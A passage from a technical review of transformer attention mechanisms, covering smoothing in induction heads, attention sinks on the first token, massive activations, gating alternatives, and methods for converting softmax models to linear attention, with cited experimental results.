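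The second comparison also has a weak baseline, because adding a constant ignores the similarity between rows. No simple formula gives the optimum for these chains, so beating the baseline doesn't show how close the models came to the optimum.

### Where else smoothing could happen

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) compared transformers with the exact Bayes-optimal predictor on several kinds of sequence, including some in which rows of the table are related. They suggest instead that attention finds the matches and accumulates counts, and the feed-forward layers learn the rule that turns counts into probabilities. They present this as a hypothesis and didn't examine the circuits.

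One of their experiments shows that a constant pseudo-count can't be the whole explanation. They trained a two-layer transformer on flips of coins that each came up heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. After ten heads in a row, the best estimate of the probability of another head is about 0.8, whereas adding one to both counts gives 11/12, or 0.92. With any constant pseudo-count, a long enough run of heads pushes the estimate above 0.8, which the best estimate never exceeds. The transformer nevertheless followed the optimal predictor closely. Over 256 flips of such coins, its total loss was 2.293 bits lower than that of a model trained on coins of every bias, close to the 2.290 bits the theory predicts.

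Soft context matching also has limits. In another task, with 64 possible tokens, all rows of the transition matrix shared an unknown preference for certain tokens. When the current token appears for the first time, it has no exact matches, so an induction head with one-token contexts and no BOS uses unigram frequencies instead. In one of the harder settings, a predictor using only those frequencies did 0.21 bits worse than the optimum. An eight-layer transformer did only about 0.01 bits worse, so it must have inferred the shared preference in some better way. Two-layer models did not come as close to the optimum on these sequences.

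A model can smooth its estimates without softmax attention. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, found that linear attention, which drops the exponential, did about as well as softmax attention at predicting Markov chains. A single layer of Mamba, a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size state from token to token, matched the optimal estimate more closely than a two-layer transformer did. In their construction for first-order chains, the state stores a count for every pair of tokens, and the output layers add the constant and normalise. They also prove that for a context of k tokens, the memory of any such recurrent network must grow at least in proportion to 2ᵏ. An attention head doesn't need to store these counts because it can look back at the earlier tokens for each prediction.

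### From small alphabets to language

Wherever the smoothing happens, training fits it to one kind of chain. Lepage and colleagues trained models on chains with 30 tokens and α = 0.1, which favours tables with a few large probabilities. For such chains, BOS would have to count as much as three exact matches. At α = 1 it would have to count as much as thirty, and a model with a fixed BOS score couldn't adjust. The models did get worse as α moved away from its training value. Models given new random token embeddings for each sequence were slightly less accurate near the training value but lost less accuracy at larger values. Lepage and colleagues didn't check whether BOS was involved.

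All of these results come from artificial sequences. D'Angelo and colleagues leave deeper models, large models and natural text to future work. The largest models Feder and Urbanke trained had 26 million parameters.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, adding one to every count would give a token that had followed both of two exact matches a probability of only 3/50,002. A language model would need to add a much smaller constant, or replace the neutral BOS vector with one that favours common words. Nobody has shown that induction heads in language models use BOS in either way. A large weight on BOS would be weaker evidence of such smoothing than a weight that falls as the number of matches grows, in line with the formula, together with a BOS value that raises the logits of common tokens.

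It is also uncertain how closely language models follow Bayesian prediction in general. Fabian Falck and colleagues, whom Feder and Urbanke cite, derived a condition that Bayesian predictors must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. They found that language models violate it.

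## Placing unneeded attention on the first token

Many heads in a language model put most of their attention weight on BOS, the beginning-of-sequence token. In a head that counts matches or smooths frequency estimates, this weight would be part of the calculation. More often, the head seems to have nothing to compute and uses BOS as an attention sink, a token that absorbs unneeded weight and adds almost nothing to the residual stream because its value vector is small.

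In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that a token is a sink only if it both receives a large weight and carries little information. In language models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token. In the older model BERT it can be a separator between sentences, and in image models it can be a patch of plain background.

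Sinks are very common in large models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that gave BOS at least 80 percent of their weight on average. These were 46 percent of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78 percent of the 16,128 heads in the 405-billion-parameter model.

### Two heads that switch off

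One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS). Barbero and colleagues liken this to an if-else statement. In a sample text, they found that the apostrophe had the longest value vector and BOS the shortest, so the head adds a lot to the residual stream just after an apostrophe and very little anywhere else.

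*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reports another head, head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, that switches between active and dormant depending on the kind of text. It is active on computer code from GitHub, where its attention patterns are varied, and dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it puts its weight on the first token.

*Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that dormancy depends on the input text, so a head that looks useless on one collection of texts may be active on another. Dormant heads appeared early in pretraining, and some heads switched between dormant and active as training went on.

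### The gate in the softmax denominator

Suppose BOS has the score s₀ and a value of exactly zero. Let Z be the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores, so that the softmax denominator is Z + exp(s₀). BOS adds nothing to the output, and the other tokens share a total weight of Z/(Z + exp(s₀)). The output is therefore

r = g × (average of the other tokens' values)

where the average uses the weights that the other tokens would have without BOS, and

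g = Z / (Z + exp(s₀)) = 1 / (1 + exp(s₀ − log Z)) = sigmoid(log Z − s₀)

The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and equals ½ at zero. The factor g gates the head's output, and the gate opens when the other tokens' scores are together high enough to outweigh BOS. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive this identity in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* and use it to compare sinks with the explicit gates in some newer models.

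With a sink score of 5, the gate takes these values:

| Other tokens | log Z | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens with a score of 0 | 3.0 | 0.12 |
| The same 20, and one with a score of 8 | 8.0 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 tokens with a score of 0 | 7.6 | 0.93 |

In the first two rows, the gate works as it should, staying nearly closed when nothing relevant is present and opening for a single relevant token. In the last row, nothing relevant is present, but so many tokens add to the denominator that the gate opens anyway. This is dispersion again, here drawing weight away from the sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that its measure of sinks tended to fall as inputs grew longer, which fits this arithmetic.

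With 2,000 tokens, the sink's score would have to rise by ln 100, or about 4.6, to bring the gate back to 0.12. A relevant token with a score of 8 would then get only 15 percent of the weight, so its score would have to rise too.

Attention on the other tokens does little harm if the average of their values is small. If those values are unrelated vectors of length 1, the average of 2,000 of them has a length of only about 0.02, so the head adds about as little as it did with twenty tokens, when most of its attention was on the first token. But a component that all the values share doesn't average out. If that component has a size of 0.3, its contribution to the head's output grows from 0.04 with twenty tokens to 0.28 with 2,000.

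Freezing the attention pattern also freezes the gate. Suppose an analyst records the pattern for the first row, then one of the twenty tokens changes so that its score rises from 0 to 8. The frozen pattern still gives that token a weight of 0.006, whereas the real head gives it 0.95. BOS also gets no credit in an attribution based on the frozen pattern, even on the original input, although removing BOS would make the head's output 8.4 times as large.

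The identity depends on the sink's value being close to zero. Fu and colleagues tested this in two Qwen3 models by setting the first token's value to zero. Doing this only in heads that gave the first token more than 75 percent of their weight on average hardly changed the average score on nine benchmarks. Doing it in every head lowered the average from 66.9 to 65.9 in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 70.4 to 64.1 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Fu and colleagues call the loss negligible, but the smaller model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 75 to 50.

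The identity therefore holds well for strong sinks. In heads with weaker sinks, the first token's value evidently carries something the model uses. Such a head outputs a mixture of that value and the average of the other tokens' values, much as the line-counting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku mix the newline's value with those of the tokens after it.

### A task that forces a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that any softmax transformer that solves one kind of task must place attention on BOS, so for that task the behavior is not just an artifact of training.

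Each input starts with BOS. One later token is a trigger, and the rest are ordinary tokens. Every token except BOS has random numbers as its content, and separate entries in its vector mark its type. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not BOS. At every other position it must output zero. This task is a simplified version of what the apostrophe head does.

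The first theorem covers a single softmax head. If the head's largest error is small enough, then on almost all inputs it must put nearly all its weight on BOS at every position except the trigger. Both proportions approach 1 as the largest error approaches 0.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. At the first position, BOS can attend only to itself, and the correct output is zero. The value of BOS must therefore be close to zero.
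2. An ordinary token just after BOS can attend only to BOS and itself. The correct output is again zero, so the token's weight on itself multiplied by its own value must be close to zero. Adding more tokens can only lower that weight. The same must then hold for whatever it takes from any other ordinary token.
3. Suppose BOS does not get nearly all the weight. Some ordinary tokens then keep a fixed share, and their values must be close to zero.
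4. At the trigger, the head needs those same values to compute the average. Take two inputs that consist of BOS, an ordinary token and a trigger, and differ only in the content of the ordinary token. The correct averages differ, but the head can't reproduce the difference, because both values are close to zero. It can still vary how much of the trigger's value it adds, but that changes the output along only one direction, and the contents can differ along others.

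For example, if an ordinary token keeps 10 percent of the weight and the error must stay below 0.001, the token's value must have a length of less than 0.01, which is far too small to supply content with a length of around 1. A token's value is the same for every position that attends to it, so the head can't make it small for ordinary positions and large for the trigger. Only the weights can differ between positions, and each position's weights must sum to one.

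ReLU attention removes that last constraint by replacing the exponential with the ReLU function, which turns negative scores into zero, and dropping the softmax denominator. In Ran-Milo's construction, the trigger gives every token except BOS a score of 1, and all other positions give every token a score of 0. Dividing by the number of tokens after BOS then produces the exact average at the trigger and zeros elsewhere, with no weight on BOS. The head needs this division because ReLU attention sums values, which helps with counting but not averaging.

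Trained models behaved as the theorems predict. On sequences of 16 tokens, a softmax head put almost all its weight on BOS at every position except the trigger, while a ReLU head put almost none on BOS and solved the task about as well.

The argument also applies to any attention mechanism whose total weight never falls below some fixed amount and in which adding a token never raises another token's weight. Sparsemax and entmax meet both conditions. They can give individual tokens a weight of exactly zero, but not all tokens at once, so they also need a sink on this task.

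The result for several layers is much weaker, guaranteeing only that at least one layer puts nearly all its weight on BOS at one or more positions other than the trigger. It also covers only stacked attention layers without feed-forward layers or a residual stream. In a language model, a feed-forward layer or another head could cancel a small unwanted output. Ran-Milo also trained models with four layers of four heads, this time with a residual stream. One head in the last layer gave BOS almost no weight, while other heads had clear sinks. The theorems explain why a softmax head that must sometimes output nothing needs a sink, but don't predict that 78 percent of the heads in a large model will have one.

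### How training concentrates the weight

To study how a sink develops, Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer model on sequences of characters that mostly followed fixed statistics for pairs of characters. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character was a copy of the one before that "t", "e" or space. The feed-forward layer learned the pair statistics, and the attention head learned to copy. Everywhere else the head attended to BOS, and removing the head did not change the predictions there.

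The model had learned both tasks almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, yet the score of BOS kept rising and its value kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this as a loop. While the value of BOS is small, weight on BOS does less harm than weight on other tokens, so training raises its score. The larger weight then makes what remains of its value more harmful, so training shrinks the value further. In a simplified model with the value held fixed, they prove that the score grows like half the logarithm of the training time. They also saw the two changes together in the open language model OLMo-7B, though the evidence for logarithmic growth was inconclusive. In the small model, replacing softmax attention with ReLU attention stopped both changes.

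Their equations also allow an outcome without a strong sink, in which BOS keeps a moderate weight and its value cancels what the other tokens contribute. This works because the mix of tokens is always the same in the simplified model, so the amount to cancel is constant. Ran-Milo's task rules out this outcome because its content is random.

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, argue that training concentrates the weights even when the task gives no reason to. They analyse a single weighted sum, in which training adjusts both the scores and the values to produce an output in a fixed direction. Let uⱼ measure how far token j's value points in that direction, and let ū be the average of these numbers, weighted by attention. Under the logistic loss, a standard measure of error in classification, training changes the two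 quantities as follows:

- token j's score changes in proportion to aⱼ(uⱼ − ū)
- uⱼ rises in proportion to aⱼ

During training, a token with a better value than average gains attention weight, and the extra weight makes its value improve faster. Varre and colleagues prove that when training starts from equal weights, one token ends up with all the weight, although equal weights with better values would have fitted the target just as well. With squared error, the gradients fade sooner, so the weight concentrates only partly on one token.

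In small transformers trained to find repeated pairs of tokens, attention functions with positive weights that sum to one produced more sink heads than other functions. Varre and colleagues also compared two language models with 7 billion parameters and matched training, one using softmax and the other a separate sigmoid for each token. Attention was far more concentrated in the softmax heads, but the comparison measured the share of weight on the highest-scoring token, whichever token that was. By this measure, a head that retrieves a name from earlier in the text would look as concentrated as one that attends mostly to BOS, so the result is better evidence for concentrated attention in general than for sinks.

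Concentrating attention on an ordinary token makes a model fragile. Varre and colleagues found that in a one-layer classifier with a single head, changing one token often reversed the prediction, even though every token in the input identified the right class. The effect weakened as they added heads and layers.

### Limiting how much tokens mix

Weight on BOS should have the opposite effect, because BOS is the same in every text. Each attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many layers of averaging, the vectors at different positions can become too alike to be useful. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing. They think sinks exist because they protect against it, since a head that puts nearly all its weight on BOS mixes in almost no information from other positions.

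They tested this in Gemma 7B by making a small change to a prompt, such as replacing "greatest" with "best". The change spread much further through the model's activations when they removed BOS from the prompt. They also derived a limit on how strongly one token can affect another through all the layers. Like an analysis that freezes the attention pattern, the derivation ignores any change in the attention weights.

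Removing BOS is a drastic test because it simultaneously opens every gate that depended on BOS. In a 120-million-parameter model trained with BOS always at the start of its input, it cut the share of sink heads from 91 percent to almost zero and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Damage this severe would probably make small changes spread further whatever the sinks were for. BOS itself is not essential, since a similar model trained without it used whichever token came first as its sink and had a loss of 2.70.

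The best evidence for the over-mixing account comes from Barbero and colleagues, who trained models on texts of different lengths. They trained each model on the same total number of tokens, and all reached similar losses. Sinks hardly formed with 128-token texts and were much more common with longer ones. This fits the account, since longer inputs give a model more to mix. But stronger sinks would also be expected if they only switched heads off, because a longer input contains more irrelevant tokens to exclude. The two explanations are compatible, since a head that switches off also stops mixing.

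### Massive activations

In many models, the tokens that act as sinks also have massive activations, a few entries in the residual stream that are often thousands of times larger than usual. Earlier work suggested that these activations cause the sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two are connected in Llama and Qwen models and shows that a model can have sinks without massive activations.

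The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer mixes nothing else into it. In the early layers, this steers almost any first token towards a direction that a feed-forward layer amplifies enormously. When placed first, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations, which are a few huge entries in the token's vector. Before the next attention layer, normalization rescales the vector to a fixed length. The huge entries account for nearly all of that length, so the other entries shrink to almost nothing. The resulting vector is nearly the same in every text, so the first token's key is nearly constant. In a sink head, the queries from most other positions line up with that key.

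*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* describes the first token's key as acting like a bias, a constant that the model adds regardless of the input. This key is shorter than other tokens' keys, but it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so its score is still high.

Sun and colleagues tried to separate attention sinks from massive activations by training models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changing how the models normalize. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

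| Normalization | Perplexity | Share of sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Also after each block, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replaced by a function that limits each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The changes removed most or nearly all of the massive activations, but the sinks remained. Training the standard model on twice as much text increased the number of sink heads but halved the size of the largest activation. Massive activations are therefore one way for a model to give the first token a constant key, and models without them do it in another way.

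Head size had a much larger effect on sinks. With 128 dimensions per head, 46 percent of heads were sink heads, compared with 4 percent at 8 dimensions. Sun and colleagues suggest that a small head has too few dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from the others. A softmax model can therefore do without most of its sinks, but shrinking the heads to remove them also made the model worse, raising its perplexity to 11.3.

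### Other ways to switch a head off

Some recent models have a substitute for the sink. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models add a learned number to the softmax denominator of each head. This extra term takes a share of the weight but has no value vector, so it works like a BOS token whose value is exactly zero. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next instead multiplies each head's output by a learned sigmoid gate computed from the residual stream at the attending position.

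The output gate ignores the other tokens' scores, so 2,000 irrelevant tokens can't open it, but a relevant token can't open it directly either. The apostrophe head is in the first layer, where the residual stream at a position contains only that position's own token, so an output gate there would receive the same input whether or not an apostrophe came before. The other substitute, a learned term in the denominator, would work for this head because the apostrophe's score enters the same denominator.

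The learned term is limited because it is the same for every query, whereas the BOS score can vary with the query. Fu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4, which has such a term, still gives the first token substantial weight, and this limit may be why.

Fu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with each kind of attention and averaged their scores on ten benchmarks:

| Attention | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2 billion |
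|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 39.5 | 42.6 | 45.5 |
| Learned term in the denominator | 40.3 | 43.3 | 46.4 |
| Output gate | 40.4 | 42.7 | 46.3 |

Both substitutes scored higher than ordinary softmax at every model size, but by less than one point. In the models with 1 billion parameters, the whole gain came from a single test of yes-or-no reading questions. These results are good evidence that replacing the sink does no harm, but only weak evidence that it helps.

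Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of output gate. When each head had its own gate, computed from the current residual stream, the sinks and massive activations disappeared and perplexity hardly changed. A single gate shared by all heads left more sinks. Constant gates, and gates that depended only on a token's position or identity, left strong sinks.

This is the most direct evidence that sinks work as gates. The models stopped forming sinks only when each head had another way to switch itself off in response to the context. The result also suggests that the training dynamics described by Varre and colleagues are not enough to produce sinks. An output gate acts after the softmax, so the softmax can still concentrate its weights during training, but the weights no longer collect on the first token. The comparison doesn't test the over-mixing account, since any closed gate stops a head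 from mixing.

### Useful, harmless or costly

Sinks are useful in an ordinary softmax model, and trying to suppress them directly may backfire. Ran-Milo warns that penalizing attention to BOS could weaken a head's ability to output nothing, or lead the model to build a sink elsewhere. Systems that process long streams of text by discarding the oldest tokens must still keep the sink tokens, because the model's output deteriorates badly without them. Sun and colleagues found that the share of sink heads was a rough sign of successful training. Badly chosen learning rates produced worse models with fewer sinks.

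Some of the problems that researchers attribute to sinks come from massive activations. These extreme values make it hard to store a model's numbers at low precision, which developers do to save memory. The normalization experiments suggest that a model can avoid most of this difficulty and keep its sinks.

Attention sinks may also make it harder to tell other tokens apart. Fu and colleagues plotted queries and keys from several models and found that in those with sinks, most queries clustered near the first token's key, while the other keys lay far from it. They argue that this leaves fewer directions for distinguishing relevant tokens from irrelevant ones, especially in long texts. Their evidence is a set of two-dimensional projections, which can't show how much the clustering reduces accuracy.

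Idle heads may be the larger waste. In the 2-billion-parameter models that Fu and colleagues trained, mostly the same few heads were active on every dataset, unlike the Llama head that becomes active on code. They added a training penalty that pushes the heads in a layer toward similar average gates. With the penalty, the ordinary softmax models scored 40.8, 43.4 and 46.8 at the three sizes. These scores beat both substitutes without the penalty, even though the softmax models still had to use the first token as their sink.

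## Converting softmax models to linear attention

A head with a learned term in its softmax denominator no longer needs a sink, but it must still score every earlier token each time the model produces a new one. The model therefore keeps the key and value of every token in memory, and the work per token grows with the length of the text. Linear attention avoids this by replacing the exponential with a function that lets a head summarize the past in a state of fixed size. Training such a model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so many researchers take a trained softmax model, replace some or all of its heads with linear ones and retrain it briefly. The converted models often do well on short questions but fail to find a specific fact in a long text.

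### A state of fixed size

A softmax head computes exp(q · kⱼ/√d) for every earlier token j. Linear attention replaces this number with φ(q) · φ(kⱼ), where φ is a feature map, a function that turns a query or key into D numbers. The output becomes

r = Σⱼ (φ(q) · φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ / Σⱼ φ(q) · φ(kⱼ)

Since φ(q) is the same in every term, it can move outside both sums:

r = φ(q)ᵀS / φ(q)ᵀz, with S = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ and z = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)

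A model can build S and z in one pass over the text, as *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) notes. Each new token adds one term to each sum, and the model can then discard the token's key and value. With 128-dimensional keys and values and D = 256, S and z together hold 33,024 numbers, as many as a softmax head stores for 129 tokens.

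"Linear" here refers to the cost, which grows in proportion to the length of the text. A frozen pattern makes a head linear in a different sense, by treating the attention weights as constants. Linear attention still computes its weights from the queries and keys of each input. Take again the three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that φ copies the exponential perfectly. If the third score rises to 2, the weights change as follows:

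| Head | First token's weight | Third token's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.67 → 0.42 | 0.09 → 0.42 |
| Linear attention with a denominator | 0.67 → 0.42 | 0.09 → 0.42 |
| Linear attention without a denominator | 7.39 → 7.39 | 1 → 7.39 |
| Frozen pattern | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.09 |

Many versions of linear attention drop z, the part of the state used to compute the denominator. Each token's weight then depends only on the query and that token's own key. When the third token's key changes, the first token's weight stays the same, as it does under a frozen pattern, but the third token's weight still changes.

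### Why the exponential is hard to replace

No finite feature map reproduces the exponential exactly. *Flexformer* (Zhang and Zhou, 2026) cites the Taylor expansion, exp(s) = 1 + s + s²/2 + …, in which each higher power of the dot product s is itself a dot product of longer vectors. For 128-dimensional keys, the squared term needs vectors with 16,384 entries, and the cubed term needs more than two million.

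Truncating the Taylor expansion of the exponential makes the attention weights less sharp. Suppose one token has a score of 10 and a thousand others have a score of 0. Softmax gives the first token 96 percent of the weight. An expansion that stops at the squared term gives it 6 percent.

Hedgehog, a conversion method from 2024, learns the feature map instead. As Benfeghoul and colleagues describe it, earlier maps failed to match two properties of the softmax: its spikiness, meaning that a few tokens can get nearly all the weight, and its monotonicity, meaning that a higher dot product always brings a higher weight. Hedgehog's map is

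φ(x) = [exp(Wx + b), exp(−Wx − b)]

where the exponential applies to each entry separately and training adjusts W and b. The half with the minus signs preserves negative signals that the other half would squash towards zero.

Rearranging the attention weights shows how much sharpness such a map can restore. Let pᵢ(j) = φᵢ(kⱼ)/zᵢ be token j's share of entry i of z. Then

aⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢ pᵢ(j), with πᵢ = φᵢ(q)zᵢ / Σₗ φₗ(q)zₗ

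The πᵢ are positive and sum to one, so the attention weights for any query are a weighted average of D sets of weights, and the query affects only the proportions πᵢ. With Hedgehog's map, each set is a softmax over the tokens, with a row of W (or its negative) as a fixed query, so it can concentrate on a few tokens.

The blend also limits how many tokens can get more than half the weight. A token can do so only if it has more than half of one of the D ready-made sets of weights, and only one token can have more than half of any set. With D = 256, at most 256 tokens can get a majority at any point in the text, whatever the query. In a text of 4,000 tokens, at least 3,744 cannot. A softmax head has no such limit if its keys all have the same length and different directions, because a long enough query can then give any token more than half the weight.

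Zhang and Zhou build φ from sines and cosines with learned frequencies. This gives a broad family of functions that includes approximations of the exponential, but the trained model doesn't have to copy the softmax.

### Forgetting and overwriting

Versions of linear attention without a denominator need another way to keep old tokens from outweighing new ones. RetNet multiplies the state by a constant slightly below 1 at every step, which gradually reduces the contribution of old tokens. Gated linear attention (GLA) uses the current token to compute the rate of this decay.

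Gated DeltaNet can also overwrite. Reading its state with a key returns the value stored under that key, and for a key of length 1, a new token with value v changes this to

new stored value = α(1 − β) × old stored value + βv

Here α controls fading and β controls overwriting, and the model computes both from the current token. With β = 1, the new value completely replaces the old one, whereas plain linear attention would add the two. Tokens with similar keys therefore compete, but the later one takes precedence regardless of the query.

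The versions differ in what they lose:

| Version | Shared denominator | Sharp exponential | Access to every past key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature map with z | kept | lost | lost |
| Hedgehog | kept | partly restored | lost |
| RetNet, GLA, Gated DeltaNet | lost | lost | lost |
| Hybrid with a softmax window | kept for recent tokens | kept for recent tokens | only within the window |
| Hybrid with some full softmax layers | kept in those layers | kept in those layers | kept in those layers |

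### The usual conversion

Most conversions take two steps. Researchers first train only the new parts, such as φ, to imitate the heads they replace. They then fine-tune the model to predict the next token or to match the original model's predictions. Many use LoRA for this, a method that learns a small, low-rank change to each weight matrix. Benfeghoul and colleagues compare four recipes:

| Recipe | Feature map | What the first step matches | Softmax it keeps |
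|---|---|---|---|
| SUPRA | learned, with ReLU | no first step | none |
| Hedgehog | learned, with exponentials | attention weights | none |
| LoLCATs | learned, with a softmax over its entries | layer outputs | recent tokens |
| Liger | a softmax over the entries of the query or key | no first step | recent tokens |

Conversion is cheap compared with the original training. LoLCATs converted Llama 3.1 8B, which had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, with 40 million.

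In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much each step matters. They converted Pythia-1B into a model without any softmax attention, using Hedgehog's feature map and several components of the recurrent network Mamba. Training on 10 billion tokens gave a perplexity of 25.7 when all of them were used for imitation and 15.7 when all were used for fine-tuning. The best split used a tenth of the tokens for imitation and the rest for fine-tuning, and reached 14.01, close to the original model's 13.86. This comparison somewhat favors the converted model, because its fine-tuning used the same collection of web text as the test.

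The largest drop was on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Accuracy fell from 42.1 to 32.7 percent. In about 80 percent of the passages, the missing word appears earlier in the text, so looking back helps a lot. The average over all predictions can therefore change little even when a model has become much worse at recalling words from the text.

### Hybrids that ignore their linear part

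Many conversions keep softmax attention for a sliding window of recent tokens and use linear attention for everything before it. Benfeghoul and colleagues tested what each part contributes. They converted two models with LoLCATs' method, using a window of 64 tokens, and then switched off parts of the attention. The scores are averages over six multiple-choice tests of common sense and knowledge, on which guessing would get about 33:

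| Active attention | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| Window and linear attention | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| Window only | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| Linear attention only | 34.8 | 33.6 |
| No attention | 34.4 | 34.2 |

The converted Mistral model didn't need its linear part. The same was true of a version of Llama 3.1 8B released by the LoLCATs team, which scored 71.1 with both parts, 71.5 with only the window and 34.0 with only linear attention.

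These tests are easy for a window because many of the questions fit, or nearly fit, into 64 tokens, leaving the linear part little or nothing to add. The linear-only scores are also a harsh measure, because the linear part was trained only on tokens outside the window and never learned to handle the nearest ones. The ablation shows that the hybrid's good scores aren't evidence of how well linear attention works, but it doesn't show that linear attention can't do better.

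To find out why the linear part had learned so little, Benfeghoul and colleagues trained new feature maps for Mistral with different targets and tested linear attention alone, before any fine-tuning. Training the feature maps to match the softmax weights gave a score of 46.9, and training linear attention alone to match the output of full softmax attention gave 47.2. Training the window and the linear part together to match that output, as LoLCATs does, gave only 35.4. The window already reproduces much of the output, so training them together probably does little to improve the linear part.

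Converting models to linear attention alone therefore worked only partly. After fine-tuning, Mistral scored 50.8, keeping half of the original model's lead over guessing. Llama 3 scored only 36.1 and Llama 3.1 only 39.4, and Benfeghoul and colleagues leave open why the Llama models are harder to convert. Even the Mistral version did no better than guessing on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### Making the linear part work

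Benfeghoul and colleagues propose three remedies. The simplest trains the linear part alone to match the softmax weights and adds the window only at inference. Their HedgeCATs method starts the same way, then fine-tunes briefly with the window on. The third, scheduled dropout, makes the model rely on its linear part by switching the window off at random during fine-tuning, 90 percent of the time in the first round, 75 percent in the second and 50 percent after that.

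| Method | Mistral-7B, both parts | Mistral-7B, window only | Llama 3 8B, both parts | Llama 3 8B, window only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs | 65.5 | 65.6 | 67.6 | 66.1 |
| Window added after training | 66.0 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 61.8 |
| HedgeCATs, one round | 65.9 | 65.1 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
| Scheduled dropout, five rounds | 66.3 | 64.0 | 68.6 | 64.7 |

The combined scores rise by less than 1.5 points, so the remedies mostly change how much each part contributes. In Mistral, HedgeCATs hardly changes even that, and the window alone scores within a point of the full hybrid. In Llama 3, the linear part's contribution under HedgeCATs falls from 3.0 points after one round of fine-tuning to 1.7 after five, which suggests that a hybrid goes back to relying on its window unless training prevents it. Every version also scores well below the original model on MMLU, with Mistral at about 45 instead of 53.5.

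A linear part that is useless alone can still help when combined with a window. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 scored 34.8 with linear attention alone, 62.6 with the window alone, and 68.7 with both. Most of the gain over the window alone came from HellaSwag, a test with longer passages. Some of that gain may have little to do with information from distant tokens. Once a text is longer than the window, a head loses the first token, which many heads use as an attention sink, and the linear part may take over that role. Comparing the hybrid with a window that always includes the first token would test this. Benfeghoul and colleagues tried the first eight tokens without the window, and Mistral scored 35.2.

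### Training on the model's own output

In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (September 2026) reported a conversion that kept all of the original model's ability to retrieve facts from long texts. They converted Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B-RL, two open models with 36 layers each. In each model, every fourth layer (nine in total) kept full softmax attention, and the other 27 switched to Gated DeltaNet.

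The first two steps follow the usual pattern. The new layers learn to match the original model's internal states on 100 million tokens, and then the whole model learns to match the original's predictions on 900 million tokens of fixed text. In a third step, the converted model generates about 2 billion tokens of its own continuations, and training moves its probabilities at every position towards the original's. The continuations start at 512 tokens and double in length whenever progress stalls, up to about 32,000.

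In the retrieval tests, the model must find one or more numbers hidden in texts of about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The converted Qwen3-4B averaged 100.0 percent, compared with 99.9 percent for the original. The best earlier model in the comparison, Zebra-Llama-8B, was converted from a different model and kept 68 percent of that model's accuracy. HypeNet-5B, which was also converted from Qwen3-4B, kept 58 percent.

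Conversion reduced other abilities more. On mathematics, the new Qwen3 hybrid kept 83 percent of its original model's average score, and the MiMo hybrid kept 93 percent. On short common-sense questions, they kept 87 and 94 percent, and several earlier conversions did better.

Nine softmax layers still have access to every past key, and any of them could find the hidden number and copy it forward, so the perfect retrieval score doesn't show that linear attention can retrieve. Raje and colleagues also trained these layers along with the rest, and their training prompts included synthetic retrieval tasks. They expect the softmax layers to support long-range access in ways the linear layers can't. The rest of their comparison is consistent with this. Conversions that kept no softmax layers, such as Llamba and QRWKV6, retrieved less than 1 percent, while the earlier hybrids retrieved between 38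 and 68 percent.

Raje and colleagues also replaced the 27 layers with softmax attention over a window of 256 tokens plus the first four tokens. Without retraining, this version of Qwen3 retrieved at most 1 percent at 32,000 tokens, so nine full softmax layers are not enough when the other layers are replaced and the model has no chance to adapt. The Gated DeltaNet version, however, had 3 billion tokens of training to adapt. Giving the windowed version the same training would show whether the linear layers contribute anything to retrieval that a window can't.

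### Is the missing competition to blame?

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Linear Attention*, argue that linear attention retrieves badly because its tokens no longer compete. Without a shared denominator, a strong match can't push down the weight of weaker ones. They also prove that under some feature maps, including ReLU, making a query longer never sharpens the attention weights, whereas in a softmax it acts like a lower temperature. (The proof doesn't cover exponential feature maps like Hedgehog's.)

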